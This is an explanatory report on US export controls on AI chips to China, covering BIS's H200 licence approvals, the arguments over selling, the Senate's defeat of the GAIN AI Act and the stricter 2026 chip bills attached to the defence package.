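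The House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS's licensing records in November 2026, and The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) carries Reuters' account of them. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Nvidia and AMD asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs to China. By May 11, BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, in 21 applications, according to Freedom Bunker.

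The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, all on the Pentagon's 2026 list, account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, the former official who worked on the 2022 controls, called this "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The department replied that its licensing followed the January rule, which added significant security requirements. Commerce could have followed that rule without doing a serious review, given what the rule leaves out.

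Nvidia also named two companies in its applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast says are fronts for smugglers. New York Times reporters found empty offices at both addresses. The public accounts don't make clear whether BIS approved sales through them.

Approved sales also had to stay within the cap. Shipping all 879,868 chips would have been legal only if American customers had already received at least 1.76 million of the same models, and shipping the full 3.4 million would have required at least 6.8 million.

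Deliveries were far behind. On July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August Nvidia said that its first H200 shipments brought in less than 1% of its $89 billion in quarterly data center revenue (The Next Web, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, 2026). But in November two people familiar with the matter said that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, which seems to contradict the earlier accounts (Reuters, via CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*).

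The figures measure different things:

| Figure | What it counts | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 million chips | What Nvidia and AMD asked to ship | December 2025 to May 2026 | The Straits Times |
| 879,868 chips | What BIS approved | By May 11, 2026 | Freedom Bunker |
| Under $890 million | Nvidia's H200 sales to China | Quarter to July 2026 | The Next Web |
| $2.4 billion | Nvidia's sales to China of all licensed Hopper chips | Quarter to October 25, 2026 | The Straits Times |
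| About 600,000 chips | H200s waiting in Hong Kong | November 2026 | CNA |
| About 10,000 chips each | H200s that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained | Months before November 2026 | CNA |

The chips were approved well before they were delivered, and none had shipped by May, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In July, Kessler described deliveries as "minimal," which fits Nvidia's small first shipments. Nvidia didn't say how much of the $2.4 billion came from the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), though some outlets treated it all as H200 revenue.

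American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse has been exported even if Beijing never lets it into the mainland. That explains how chips could leave the United States without reaching their buyers, but it doesn't fully explain the reported stockpile of 600,000. If Nvidia charged about $25,000 a chip, which is a guess, its revenue from both quarters would account for at most about 130,000 chips. Either Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of the Hong Kong stock as sold, or the chips got there some other way, or Reuters' sources were wrong. The revenue figures are more reliable, since Nvidia is legally responsible for them and the stockpile figure comes from two anonymous sources.

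Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped its licensed shipments to China. The halt cost the company little, since the sales had been about 2% of revenue. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, who said China had largely refused to accept the chips. Nvidia also kept other business in China. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

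### The case for selling

The argument about dependence is mostly about software. Developers usually write AI programs for Nvidia's chips in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving a large project to another company's chips can take months. If Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, the tools and open models they publish will run best on American chips. If they have to switch to Huawei, they will find the bugs in its software, pay for its next generation of chips and eventually give buyers in other countries a real alternative to Nvidia. Kress told investors in August 2025 that Nvidia wanted to "win the support of every developer" and that American technology could become the world standard.

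Huawei's progress made this more urgent. Moolenaar's December letter to Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), quotes reports on the White House's deliberations. Officials had concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses Blackwell chips, and that Huawei might make a few million Ascend 910C chips in 2026. If they were right, a ban would cost American companies sales without denying China much computing power. Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025) reports that Trump said H200 sales would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips.

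Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes the administration's policy as managed access, in which China could buy the H200 but not Blackwell or the newer Rubin chips. This is close to the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan had rejected in 2022. Both rest on the bet that a rival who can always buy slightly older chips will be less determined to make its own.

Money was another reason. "Every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy," Kress said, according to Fortune (2025). Chip design is expensive, and a company that sells more chips can spread the cost over more units and invest more in the next design. In early 2025, before the licence requirement, Nvidia's H20 sales exceeded its entire research budget for the quarter.

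The last argument was that loosening chip controls was worth it to protect America's supply of rare earths. These metals go into the strong magnets in car motors, missiles and fighter jets, and China refines most of the world's supply. When Beijing restricts them, American factories can be in trouble within months, whereas a shipment of older chips helps China gradually. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the H20 ban and its reversal came while the administration faced new Chinese curbs on rare earths. Later in 2025, in talks to delay further Chinese curbs, Trump postponed for a year a rule that would have restricted exports to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies.

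### Was it a good bargain?

The argument that Nvidia needs revenue from China to fund research is the weakest. In the quarter when it wrote off its H20s, Nvidia spent about $4 billion on research and $14.1 billion on buying back its own shares, so it wasn't short of money for chip design.

The claim that Huawei had matched Nvidia depended on comparing complete systems. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses 384 chips, more than five times as many as the 72 in Nvidia's NVL72. Moolenaar made this point in his letter and added that Huawei had made its gains with chips obtained illegally through shell companies, which bought them from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reports that he expected Huawei's next chip to be a step backwards because Chinese factories would have to make it. He took this as proof that the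 controls were working. How many chips Huawei can make is still in dispute, but a shortage of good chips gives it a reason to link so many weak ones.

Lutnick's claims that the H20 gave China little and that it would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology were also hard to reconcile. If those companies could already buy a chip as good or better, only Nvidia's CUDA software could have kept them dependent.

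A larger problem with the dependence argument is that Beijing understood it. Greg Allen, the think tank analyst who had credited CSET with shaping the original controls, told Reuters that nothing would dissuade China from ending its reliance on American technology. He said the only choice was whether to sell it the means to make that "fast and convenient". A Congressional Research Service report notes that Chinese policy already restricts foreign companies' access to the market as domestic ones catch up. Washington had also strengthened Beijing's case for self-reliance in April 2025 by showing that it could cut off the H20 overnight, which gave Beijing reason not to let its industry depend on the next chip.

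According to CNA, The Information reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials might let companies buy fewer than 200,000 H200s in total for training models, but wanted them to use Chinese chips first for running finished models. This policy would give China American chips for the work that Chinese chips do worst and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser and a strong supporter of selling abroad, had already said in January that China was "rejecting" the H200.

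Nvidia has some evidence on its side, since Chinese companies clearly want its products. CNA's sources said an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market by October 2026, three times the price a year earlier. The companies do depend on Nvidia, but the Chinese government has different priorities and decides how far they may act on that dependence.

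The rare earth bargain is harder to judge, because nobody knows what Beijing would have done without it. It didn't secure lasting restraint, since China announced sweeping new export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals in October 2025, three months after the H20 reversal. US concessions also grew. According to AsiaOne's report, the Commerce Department held off in 2026 on adding more than 100 companies to the Entity List, including DeepSeek and a leading memory chip maker, to avoid angering Beijing. Meeks complained in July that the department hadn't added a Chinese company since October, the longest gap in over a decade, and that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip". A single trade of old chips for magnets can be defended, but repeated concessions are harder to defend because they reward China for threatening the supply again.

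It's also possible that the administration had less of a strategy than either side assumed. Some officials told The Wire China that the deals with Nvidia and AMD reflected a policy vacuum, because the administration had gutted the National Security Council and other bodies that used to drive export policy, leaving decisions to the president's whim. The changing explanations and Huang's personal access fit this account better than they fit a careful plan. Mast, however, said in December 2025 that Kessler had privately told him of "a very specific strategy", which he summed up as "Dominate", according to Fox News' *Trump's green light for Nvidia sales to China sparks alarm*. By the following November, Mast was publishing the licence records and saying that America's most advanced chips should never end up in Chinese hands.

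### Two kinds of objection

Security hawks quickly objected. A group of security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration wrote to Lutnick that the H20 reversal was "a strategic misstep" that endangered America's economic and military edge in AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar's Democratic counterpart, called the decision dangerously inconsistent with the administration's earlier position, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). In January 2026 Mast said in a House Foreign Affairs Committee statement that Nvidia wanted to sell "the cutting edge of warfare" to companies that spied on the United States. Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to "starve China of the compute they need to compete", according to another statement from the Foreign Affairs Committee.

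Nvidia responded to concerns about military use by saying that the Chinese armed forces would avoid American chips for security reasons. That may be true of weapons, but Tencent or Alibaba could still run models for the state on the same servers they use for everyone else.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy nonprofit closer to the safety side, objected too, but hardly mentioned the risks that worry safety advocates most. When China told its largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip in September 2025, the group's spokesman, MacKenzie, warned in *China bans tech companies from buying Nvidia AI chips* that Chinese competitors had a history of obtaining American trade secrets and then shutting off purchases. He said chip policy should put American AI developers first, along with allies and partners. He didn't mention pathogens or loss of control. A security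 hawk could have agreed with all of this, and so could Warren, who had complained that American companies and universities were waiting months or years for chips while Nvidia got permission to sell to China.

Arguing this way was practical because a senator who isn't worried about runaway AI may still care about a university that can't get GPUs. But it left the safety advocates' own questions out of the public debate. The January rule requires tests of the chips but not of the models that companies train on them, and in the objections above, no one asked for that to change.

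The deeper difference is over whether to use the controls as a bargaining chip. Hawks like Tarun Chhabra, who had warned against trading advanced technology for minerals, think the controls shouldn't be bargained away at all. Belfield and O'Keefe wanted governments to trade access to chips for inspections and safety rules. Someone who shares their hopes would object to the terms of the H20 and H200 deals. Washington got a share of the revenue and some relief on rare earths, but China made no promises about how it would develop AI, and the United States used up some of the leverage it would need for a safety agreement.

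Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) fits neither camp. It argues that Biden and Trump both treated chips as something to withhold or trade, when better algorithms and smuggling were making chips matter less. It proposes adding limits on how much computing power developers can use for training, checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud, and restrictions on what those users may ask the models to do. These measures are closer to what safety advocates want than anything in the January rule.

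In 2025 Congress was considering the GAIN AI Act, a narrower measure that hawks and safety groups could both support. It would have required chipmakers to meet American demand before selling advanced chips to China. Americans for Responsible Innovation drew attention to the bill while it was in the Senate's draft of the annual defence law.

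## How was the GAIN AI Act defeated?

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling advanced AI chips to China. The Republican senator Jim Banks proposed it with Elizabeth Warren, and the Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill. Two months later, congressional negotiators left it out of the final text after the White House asked them to. Nvidia had lobbied against the act that autumn and called its supporters "AI doomers", a mocking term for people who think AI could destroy humanity.

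### What sellers would have had to do

Banks and Warren filed their amendment, the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (Congressional Record, 2025), on September 2, 2025. It would have required a company applying for a licence to sell advanced chips to an embargoed country such as China to certify that Americans had a right of first refusal. The company had to announce the sale, with its price and quantity, wait at least 15 business days, and give preference to any American who wanted some or all of the chips on the same terms. It also had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders for that chip or a comparable one, that it expected the sale to cause none, and that it wasn't offering foreigners a better deal. Without this certification, BIS had to refuse the licence.

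The amendment targeted the H20. It reused the 2023 limits, which the H20 falls just under, but it also covered any chip with at least 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, about a third of what the H20 has.

Banks introduced a revised version as a separate bill on November 6. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) addresses several complaints about the original text.

| | September amendment | November bill |
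|---|---|---|
| Sales that need a licence | To any country outside a list of allies and partners | To buyers based in, or owned from, a country of concern |
| Countries covered by the priority rule | Embargoed countries, and countries that host or plan to host their military or intelligence bases | Embargoed countries, Hong Kong and Macau |
| Chips | Any chip above the limits | Data center chips only |
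| Public notice | Must include price and quantity | Need not reveal prices, customers or contract terms |
| Backlog | Not defined | Documented orders that the seller can't fill within standard lead times |
| Trusted American companies | No exemption | May ship chips to their own data centers in other countries without a licence |

Under the November version, Nvidia would have had to post a notice and wait before selling, for example, 10,000 H20s to Tencent. If an American startup had asked for 500 of them and taken real steps to buy them, Nvidia would have had to sell it the chips. Few Americans would have asked, though, since they could buy much better chips. The backlog test would have been harder to pass because it also covered chips that relied on a similar production process or supply. An overdue American order for H200s could have blocked the sale to Tencent.

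So the bill would have worked much like a ban while American buyers were queuing, and hardly at all once the queue cleared. Its effect also depended heavily on what counted as overdue. If a year's wait had become standard for the industry, a seller could have claimed that it had no backlog. BIS would have written the guidance on this, and by then the administration opposed the idea.

### From the Senate to the final text

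Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, put the GAIN AI Act in a package of amendments to the defence bill. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that in late September David Sacks was urging Senate Republicans to remove it. They left it in, and on October 9 the Senate passed the defence bill 77 to 20. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) counts the act among the noncontroversial amendments. Senators never voted on it separately, so the 77 votes are weak evidence of how many would have defied Nvidia.

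The House had passed its own defence bill in September without the measure, so the negotiators who combined the House and Senate versions had to decide whether to include it. Supporters tried to strengthen their position with a companion text, which the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) published in late October, and with the November Senate bill, which had six sponsors, including the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer.

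On November 19, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that administration officials were calling key lawmakers, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, to keep the measure out. Sacks now had the support of the White House Office of Legislative Affairs, and Axios put the bill's chances at "slim to none". The negotiators released the final text on December 7. They had removed the chip provision, according to Spiegelstuff (2025), a blog that reposts press reports. On December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

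### Who wanted the bill

Banks called the GAIN AI Act "simply an American first amendment" on the podcast of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Bannon's listeners were unlikely to side with a big technology company. Warren said small businesses and startups shouldn't have to wait behind China's technology giants.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and American Compass, a conservative think tank that favours industrial policy, wrote to the Senate's leaders on September 9. They argued that chips for China would use the same scarce memory and packaging lines as chips for Americans, and that smaller American buyers would suffer most. Some analysts expected packaging, the stage at which a manufacturer joins the processor to its memory, to remain a bottleneck until 2028. In the letter, they mentioned national security and smuggling but no danger from AI itself.

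A second letter followed the week Trump met President Xi Jinping for trade talks. Its signers included Matt Pottinger and David Feith from Trump's first administration, Chris McGuire from Biden's, and Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (MacKenzie, *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*).

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a group best known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, also backed the bill. Its policy lead, Brian McGrail, summed up the bill as "America First, for AI", according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. The benefit for safety isn't obvious, because the bill set no conditions on the models anyone trained, and every chip it kept from China would probably have gone to an American developer. It could have helped safety only by widening the American lead,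 and only if American companies used the extra time to work on safety.

Microsoft supported the bill publicly and Amazon's cloud unit supported it privately, while Meta and Google took no position, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). Microsoft and Amazon are among the largest buyers of AI chips, but the bill's exemption for trusted companies was probably worth more to them than first refusal on H20s, since Microsoft had already lobbied against the diffusion rule's limits on its data centers abroad. To qualify for the exemption, a company would have had to keep most of its AI computing power in the United States, meet security standards and pass annual audits.

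According to the same report, Anthropic backed the bill. Most other AI developers stayed quiet. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer this was because, if you need chips from Nvidia, "they can move you to the back of the line".

### "Doomer science fiction"

Nvidia responded within two days of the amendment's filing. In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025), it said that Biden's diffusion rule was based on doomer science fiction and that nobody should revive it, and that pundits were "feeding fake news to Congress about chip supply". Over the following weeks, the company told Republicans that left-wing doomers were behind the new bill.

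The label fit the diffusion rule better than the GAIN AI Act. The rule had controlled model weights, partly to give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models, whereas the act dealt only with who got chips first. Some of the bill's supporters were safety advocates, and critics could point to the money safety donors had spent on think tanks and congressional fellows. But the sponsor was a Trump ally who was promoting the bill on Bannon's podcast.

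Leicht, who writes about AI politics, has a good explanation for why Sacks and his allies blamed effective altruists. If they had attacked conservatives who worry about jobs or children's safety, powerful Republicans who share those worries would have retaliated. There were "no effective altruists in the GOP", so blaming that group was safe.

The attack also appeared in an article that didn't mention chips, Nvidia or the GAIN AI Act. In *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*, Erwin, who works for the conservative lobbying group Americans for Tax Reform, called effective altruism a "woke crusade against American tech and energy" and a gift to Huawei. His argument is hard to apply to the bill, whose supporters wanted China to have fewer chips. It works only if restrictions help Huawei more than they hurt Chinese AI developers, which was Nvidia's actual argument and doesn't depend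 on any claim about doomers.

### The price of the campaign

Banks told Huang at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, Eastland of Bloomberg reported. The $5 million figure is Banks's own. The quarterly lobbying reports that companies file with Congress give only one total and a list of the issues lobbied on, so they couldn't show what Nvidia spent on a single bill.

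Even if Banks is right, the sum was trivial for Nvidia, whose H20 sales in early 2025 brought in that much about every two hours. Amazon and Microsoft could have matched it just as easily, so it's unlikely that the bill's supporters were simply outspent.

Warren suggested at the same hearing that other payments mattered more. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records her list: $1 million from Huang for Trump's inauguration, another $1 million to dine with him at Mar-a-Lago, and $25 million that Nvidia pledged for the new White House ballroom. None of this proves that Nvidia bought the outcome, but the payments may have helped persuade officials to listen to Huang. *Jensen Huang Held White House, Capitol Meetings on Export Controls* (Mason, Nellis and Sophia, 2025) quotes him telling the podcaster Joe Rogan that administration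 officials were "always available" when he called.

Huang met Trump on December 3, and then Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* reports that he told reporters the GAIN AI Act was "even more detrimental to the United States" than the diffusion rule and that lawmakers were wise to drop it. The article presents the bill's removal as following soon after the meeting. But Axios had all but written off the bill two weeks earlier, so the meeting can't have had much effect on the outcome.

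Jensen Huang's meeting with Republican senators didn't win them all over. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025) reports that Mike Rounds of South Dakota found the discussion healthy, while John Kennedy of Louisiana skipped it because he didn't consider Huang an objective source on selling chips to China.

### Was there a shortage?

The strongest claim against the bill was that the problem it addressed didn't exist. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell, quotes Nvidia's assurance that it never deprived American customers of chips to serve others. It also cites Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said in July 2025 that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years.

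On an August earnings call, however, Huang had told investors that everything was sold out, including the H100 and H200. Nvidia later said he had been talking about cloud rentals rather than chip sales. Rentals and sales are different, but cloud companies buy the chips they rent out, and they will want more if all of those chips are in use. Gregory Allen, who works at the same think tank as Howell, told Transformer that since 2022 demand had far exceeded what TSMC could make for Nvidia. According to the September letter, buyers in late 2024 had booked Nvidia's Blackwell line about 12 months ahead.

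Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, thought such waits were a normal part of ordering advanced GPUs. That may be true of any single order, but it doesn't help Nvidia much, because buyers still face a long wait even if they expected it.

Nvidia had a stronger case on the H20. It said that selling H20s had "no impact" on its supply of other chips. That was true of the H20s already in its warehouses, which nobody could turn back into H200s, but probably not of new ones. An H20 uses as much silicon as an H100, so each new one would have taken silicon that could have gone into a much faster chip. McGrail made the same point when he said that Nvidia could build more Blackwells for Americans instead.

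Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) offers a better version of the objection, that American companies were running out of electricity before they ran out of chips. A company that lacks the power to run more chips gains little from priority access to them. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in October that the bottleneck might be power and could later move to chips. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said that in recent years the company had been short of space or power, not really of GPUs.

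Yet Amazon and Microsoft both supported the bill, which suggests that they either expected a chip shortage or mainly wanted something else from the bill, such as the exemption. Electrical power was also less of a problem for a university that needed a few hundred GPUs than for a company building at Amazon's scale.

The September letter turned the no-shortage claim against Nvidia, arguing that if chips were plentiful, the company could fill its American orders, certify that it had done so, and sell to China as before. This reply was good but incomplete, because Nvidia would also have had to promise that a sale wouldn't cause a backlog in the following 12 months. Brookings warned that officials could use hindsight to punish an honest forecast that turned out to be wrong. The November text reduced that risk by basing the judgment on what the seller knew at the time, including what it had told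 investors. But this was little help to Nvidia, whose chief executive had just announced that everything was sold out.

### Was it the diffusion rule again?

Huang, Howell and Nvidia's spokespeople all compared the bill to the diffusion rule, which Republicans had already rejected. But the version that Banks and Warren filed as an amendment did not put American buyers ahead of those in Europe and Britain, although Tom's Hardware reported that the bill did. The amendment required no licence for exports to countries in three of the export rules' country groups, which include Poland, one of the allies that the diffusion rule had offended.

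The comparison had some basis in the September text, which would have required a licence for chip sales to countries outside those groups, such as Malaysia. The letter to the Senate therefore went too far in saying that the act placed no restrictions on partners. The text could also have applied to a country that hosted a Chinese base, and in 2021 American officials reportedly suspected China of building one in the United Arab Emirates. Applying it to the Emirates would have complicated Trump's plan to sell them hundreds of thousands of chips.

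By November, the new bill had little in common with the diffusion rule. It had no national caps, and its licence requirement covered only buyers tied to countries of concern, most of whom already needed a licence. It kept the rule's idea of trusted American companies that hold at least half of their computing power in the United States, but this part made exports easier. Howell was mistaken that the rule made chip companies keep half of their output for American users. The 50% requirement applied to where data center operators put their chips.

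Howell's charge of protectionism was fairer. He argued that the bill rationed chips in favour of American customers instead of protecting national security, and its supporters more or less said so. If chips are dangerous in Chinese hands, it shouldn't matter whether an American startup wants them. A hawk could support the bill in 2025 because the chip shortage made it restrictive, but the restriction would have ended with the shortage. Howell weakened his argument by saying that the chips in question weren't otherwise restricted for Chinese users, when the H20 had needed a licence since April.

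Brookings also worried that Chinese buyers who might lose a deal to an American buyer at the last minute would offer less or go elsewhere, and that public notices would help foreign competitors. The November bill mostly solved the second problem by letting sellers keep prices and customers secret. The first problem was real, but most of the bill's supporters would have welcomed it. Brookings' criticism at least ran against the position of two of its donors, Amazon and Microsoft.

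### What decided it

The "doomer" label did not split the alliance. Two months into the campaign, hawks from Trump's first administration signed a letter with Carson, and the bill had gained Cotton and McCormick as Republican sponsors. The label may have put off some undecided House Republicans, though none is known to have said so. Safety groups had avoided talking about catastrophe from the beginning, so it's hard to blame Nvidia for that choice.

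The FIGHT China Act, which limited American investment in Chinese AI and other military technologies, was also in the Senate's version of the defence bill but not the House's. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that sources expected the FIGHT China Act to survive and the GAIN AI Act to be dropped, and limits on such investment did become law. So a measure could become law without being in the House's version, and Congress was willing to be tough on China. The main differences were that the GAIN AI Act would have reduced sales at the world's most valuable company and that the White House was working to stop the Act.

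The White House failed, however, to get Congress to use the defence bill to block state AI laws, which Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) called a significant loss for Trump and Sacks. That proposal had publicly divided Republicans, and the White House had to persuade negotiators to add it. Keeping the GAIN AI Act out was easier because a few leaders could drop it in private without a vote.

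It's harder to say whether Huang's access or Sacks's convictions moved the White House. Sacks had wanted American chips to dominate world markets well before this bill, and by September he was lobbying against it. Leicht thinks Nvidia no longer needed Sacks, because the company mattered so much to the stock market that it influenced the president directly. Fedasiuk (2025) called the lobbying one of the administration's more baffling policy reversals in *The White House Risks Squandering Its Own AI Leadership*. The lobbying made more sense once Trump had announced the H200 sales, which the bill would have made much harder.

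According to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*, some officials had also argued against the act on the grounds that the Commerce Department already had the authority to control these exports. In January 2026, the department required certificates from H200 sellers that came close to what Banks had asked for, but they gave American buyers no right to the chips, and BIS could change the rule at any time.

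## Why did Congress turn back to stricter limits in 2026?

In December 2025 congressional negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. A year later they agreed to attach three much stricter chip bills to the next one. On December 4, 2026, Eastland reported that Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval the bills needed. The bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, require a way to check whether exported chips have been smuggled, and push allies to sell China fewer chipmaking tools.

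A House committee had approved versions of all three by the end of April. In the autumn, a scandal at Nvidia and a Democratic election victory helped them advance beyond the stage at which the GAIN AI Act had failed.

By mid-November, lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports the House Foreign Affairs Committee's vote on the first, and a letter that American Compass published in support of the bills reports the committee's votes on the next two.

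| Bill | What it would do | Progress in the House | In the defence package on December 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban the best chips for China and send other chip licences to Congress for review | Committee approved it 42–2 in January | Yes |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to check whether exported chips have been diverted | Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26 | Yes |
| MATCH Act | Bring allies' limits on chipmaking tools into line with American ones | Committee approved it 36–8 on April 22 | Yes |
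| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department license the use of chips over the internet | The full House passed it | No, though the AI OVERWATCH Act covers some of the same ground |

### What Congress would review

The January 2026 rule on H200 sales left every decision to BIS, which could also rewrite the rule at any time. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would limit that freedom. Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren introduced the bill on April 30 with two more senators from each party. It divides data center chips into two classes.

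The bill's "restricted" chips include any with a TPP of 21,000 or more, such as the B200. BIS would have to refuse every licence to sell them to companies based in, or owned from, China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba. "Covered" chips are less powerful, and BIS could license them only after showing the licence to Congress. They include the H200. The H20 is also covered, because the bill counts any data center chip with at least 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

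Chip models that first went on sale after January 1, 2026 would face the 2023 rule's much lower limits, so Nvidia couldn't design a new one for China just under the higher limits. The H200's generation would remain the most powerful China could buy, however far American chips advance. This is the kind of fixed limit Jake Sullivan wanted in 2022, and it would end the Trump administration's managed access.

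If Tencent ordered 50,000 H200s, BIS would have to send the application and the proposed licence to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days if it sent them during the summer. BIS would have to certify that the sale wouldn't reduce the supply of chips to Americans or the American lead in total installed computing power. It would also have to certify that enforceable safeguards ensured that Tencent "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities, even indirectly. Finally, it would have to explain how the licence dealt with Chinese laws that oblige companies to help the security agencies, a point Tarun Chhabra had made about Chinese cloud companies for years. Officials would struggle to certify all this honestly for Tencent, which is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military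 companies.

The Senate bill makes BIS wait 30 days but gives Congress no special power to stop the sale. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Brian Mast offered in late June, would let Congress block a licence by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, notes that Congress has overseen arms sales in the same way since 1976. That precedent should worry hawks, because Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. A joint resolution needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, and Trump vetoed three such resolutions in 2019.

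The review would probably do more by making licences public. Gregory Meeks and Warren read the first H200 licence in March but couldn't legally disclose its contents. Under Mast's text, a joint resolution could name the buyer and the number of chips, so members could object publicly before the chips shipped.

Both texts would also cancel every existing licence for covered chips, including the approvals for nearly 880,000 chips. BIS would then have to refuse new applications within one business day until two weeks after the administration sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The strategy would have to include an assessment of whether China would slow its own chip production if it could buy American chips, as Howard Lutnick and Nvidia had claimed. Neither text sets a deadline for the strategy, so the administration could end the freeze in a month or let it run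 for years.

### Is the Blackwell ban permanent?

Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban, while Eastland describes one of at least 18 months, because the drafts differ. The April Senate bill and Mast's June amendment both order BIS to deny all licences for restricted chips, with no end date. In July, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) announced a softer version that affirms Trump's existing policy and extends it for 18 months. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news report that his staff reposted the next day, adds that senators had cut the period from two years.

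Lau and colleagues describe revised language that lawmakers circulated in November. Eastland's later report covers the package that negotiators approved, so its figure of 18 months is the better one. The negotiators had not released the final text by December 4, and it could still differ.

The open-ended version is also not fully permanent, because BIS could redefine which chips are restricted starting two years after the administration delivered its strategy. A committee of the departments that review exports would have to approve the change by majority vote, and the change could not harm national security. An 18-month ban that began in December 2026 would expire in June 2028, while Trump was still in office. BIS could keep refusing licences after that, as it does now, but the president would again decide.

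### Chipmaking tools and rented chips

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) targets China's ability to make its own chips. American officials would first negotiate with key allies such as the Netherlands and Japan. The administration would then have to apply American limits to foreign companies' sales, as it already does with chips under the foreign direct product rule. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China.

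Earlier drafts would have stopped ASML's staff from servicing some of the scanners Chinese factories already own. Scanners print circuit patterns on silicon and need regular maintenance, so a ban on servicing them could have hurt those factories sooner than a ban on new machines. Under the version negotiators accepted, ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools, and the effect would depend on how often officials granted permission.

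The MATCH Act is also the hawks' answer to Nvidia's claim that export controls strengthen Huawei. Supporters expect the bill to make it harder for China to develop chips that compete with Nvidia's, according to a Reuters explainer in The Standard. If they're right, controls on chips need to be paired with controls on chipmaking tools, because chip controls give Huawei customers and tool controls limit what it can make for them.

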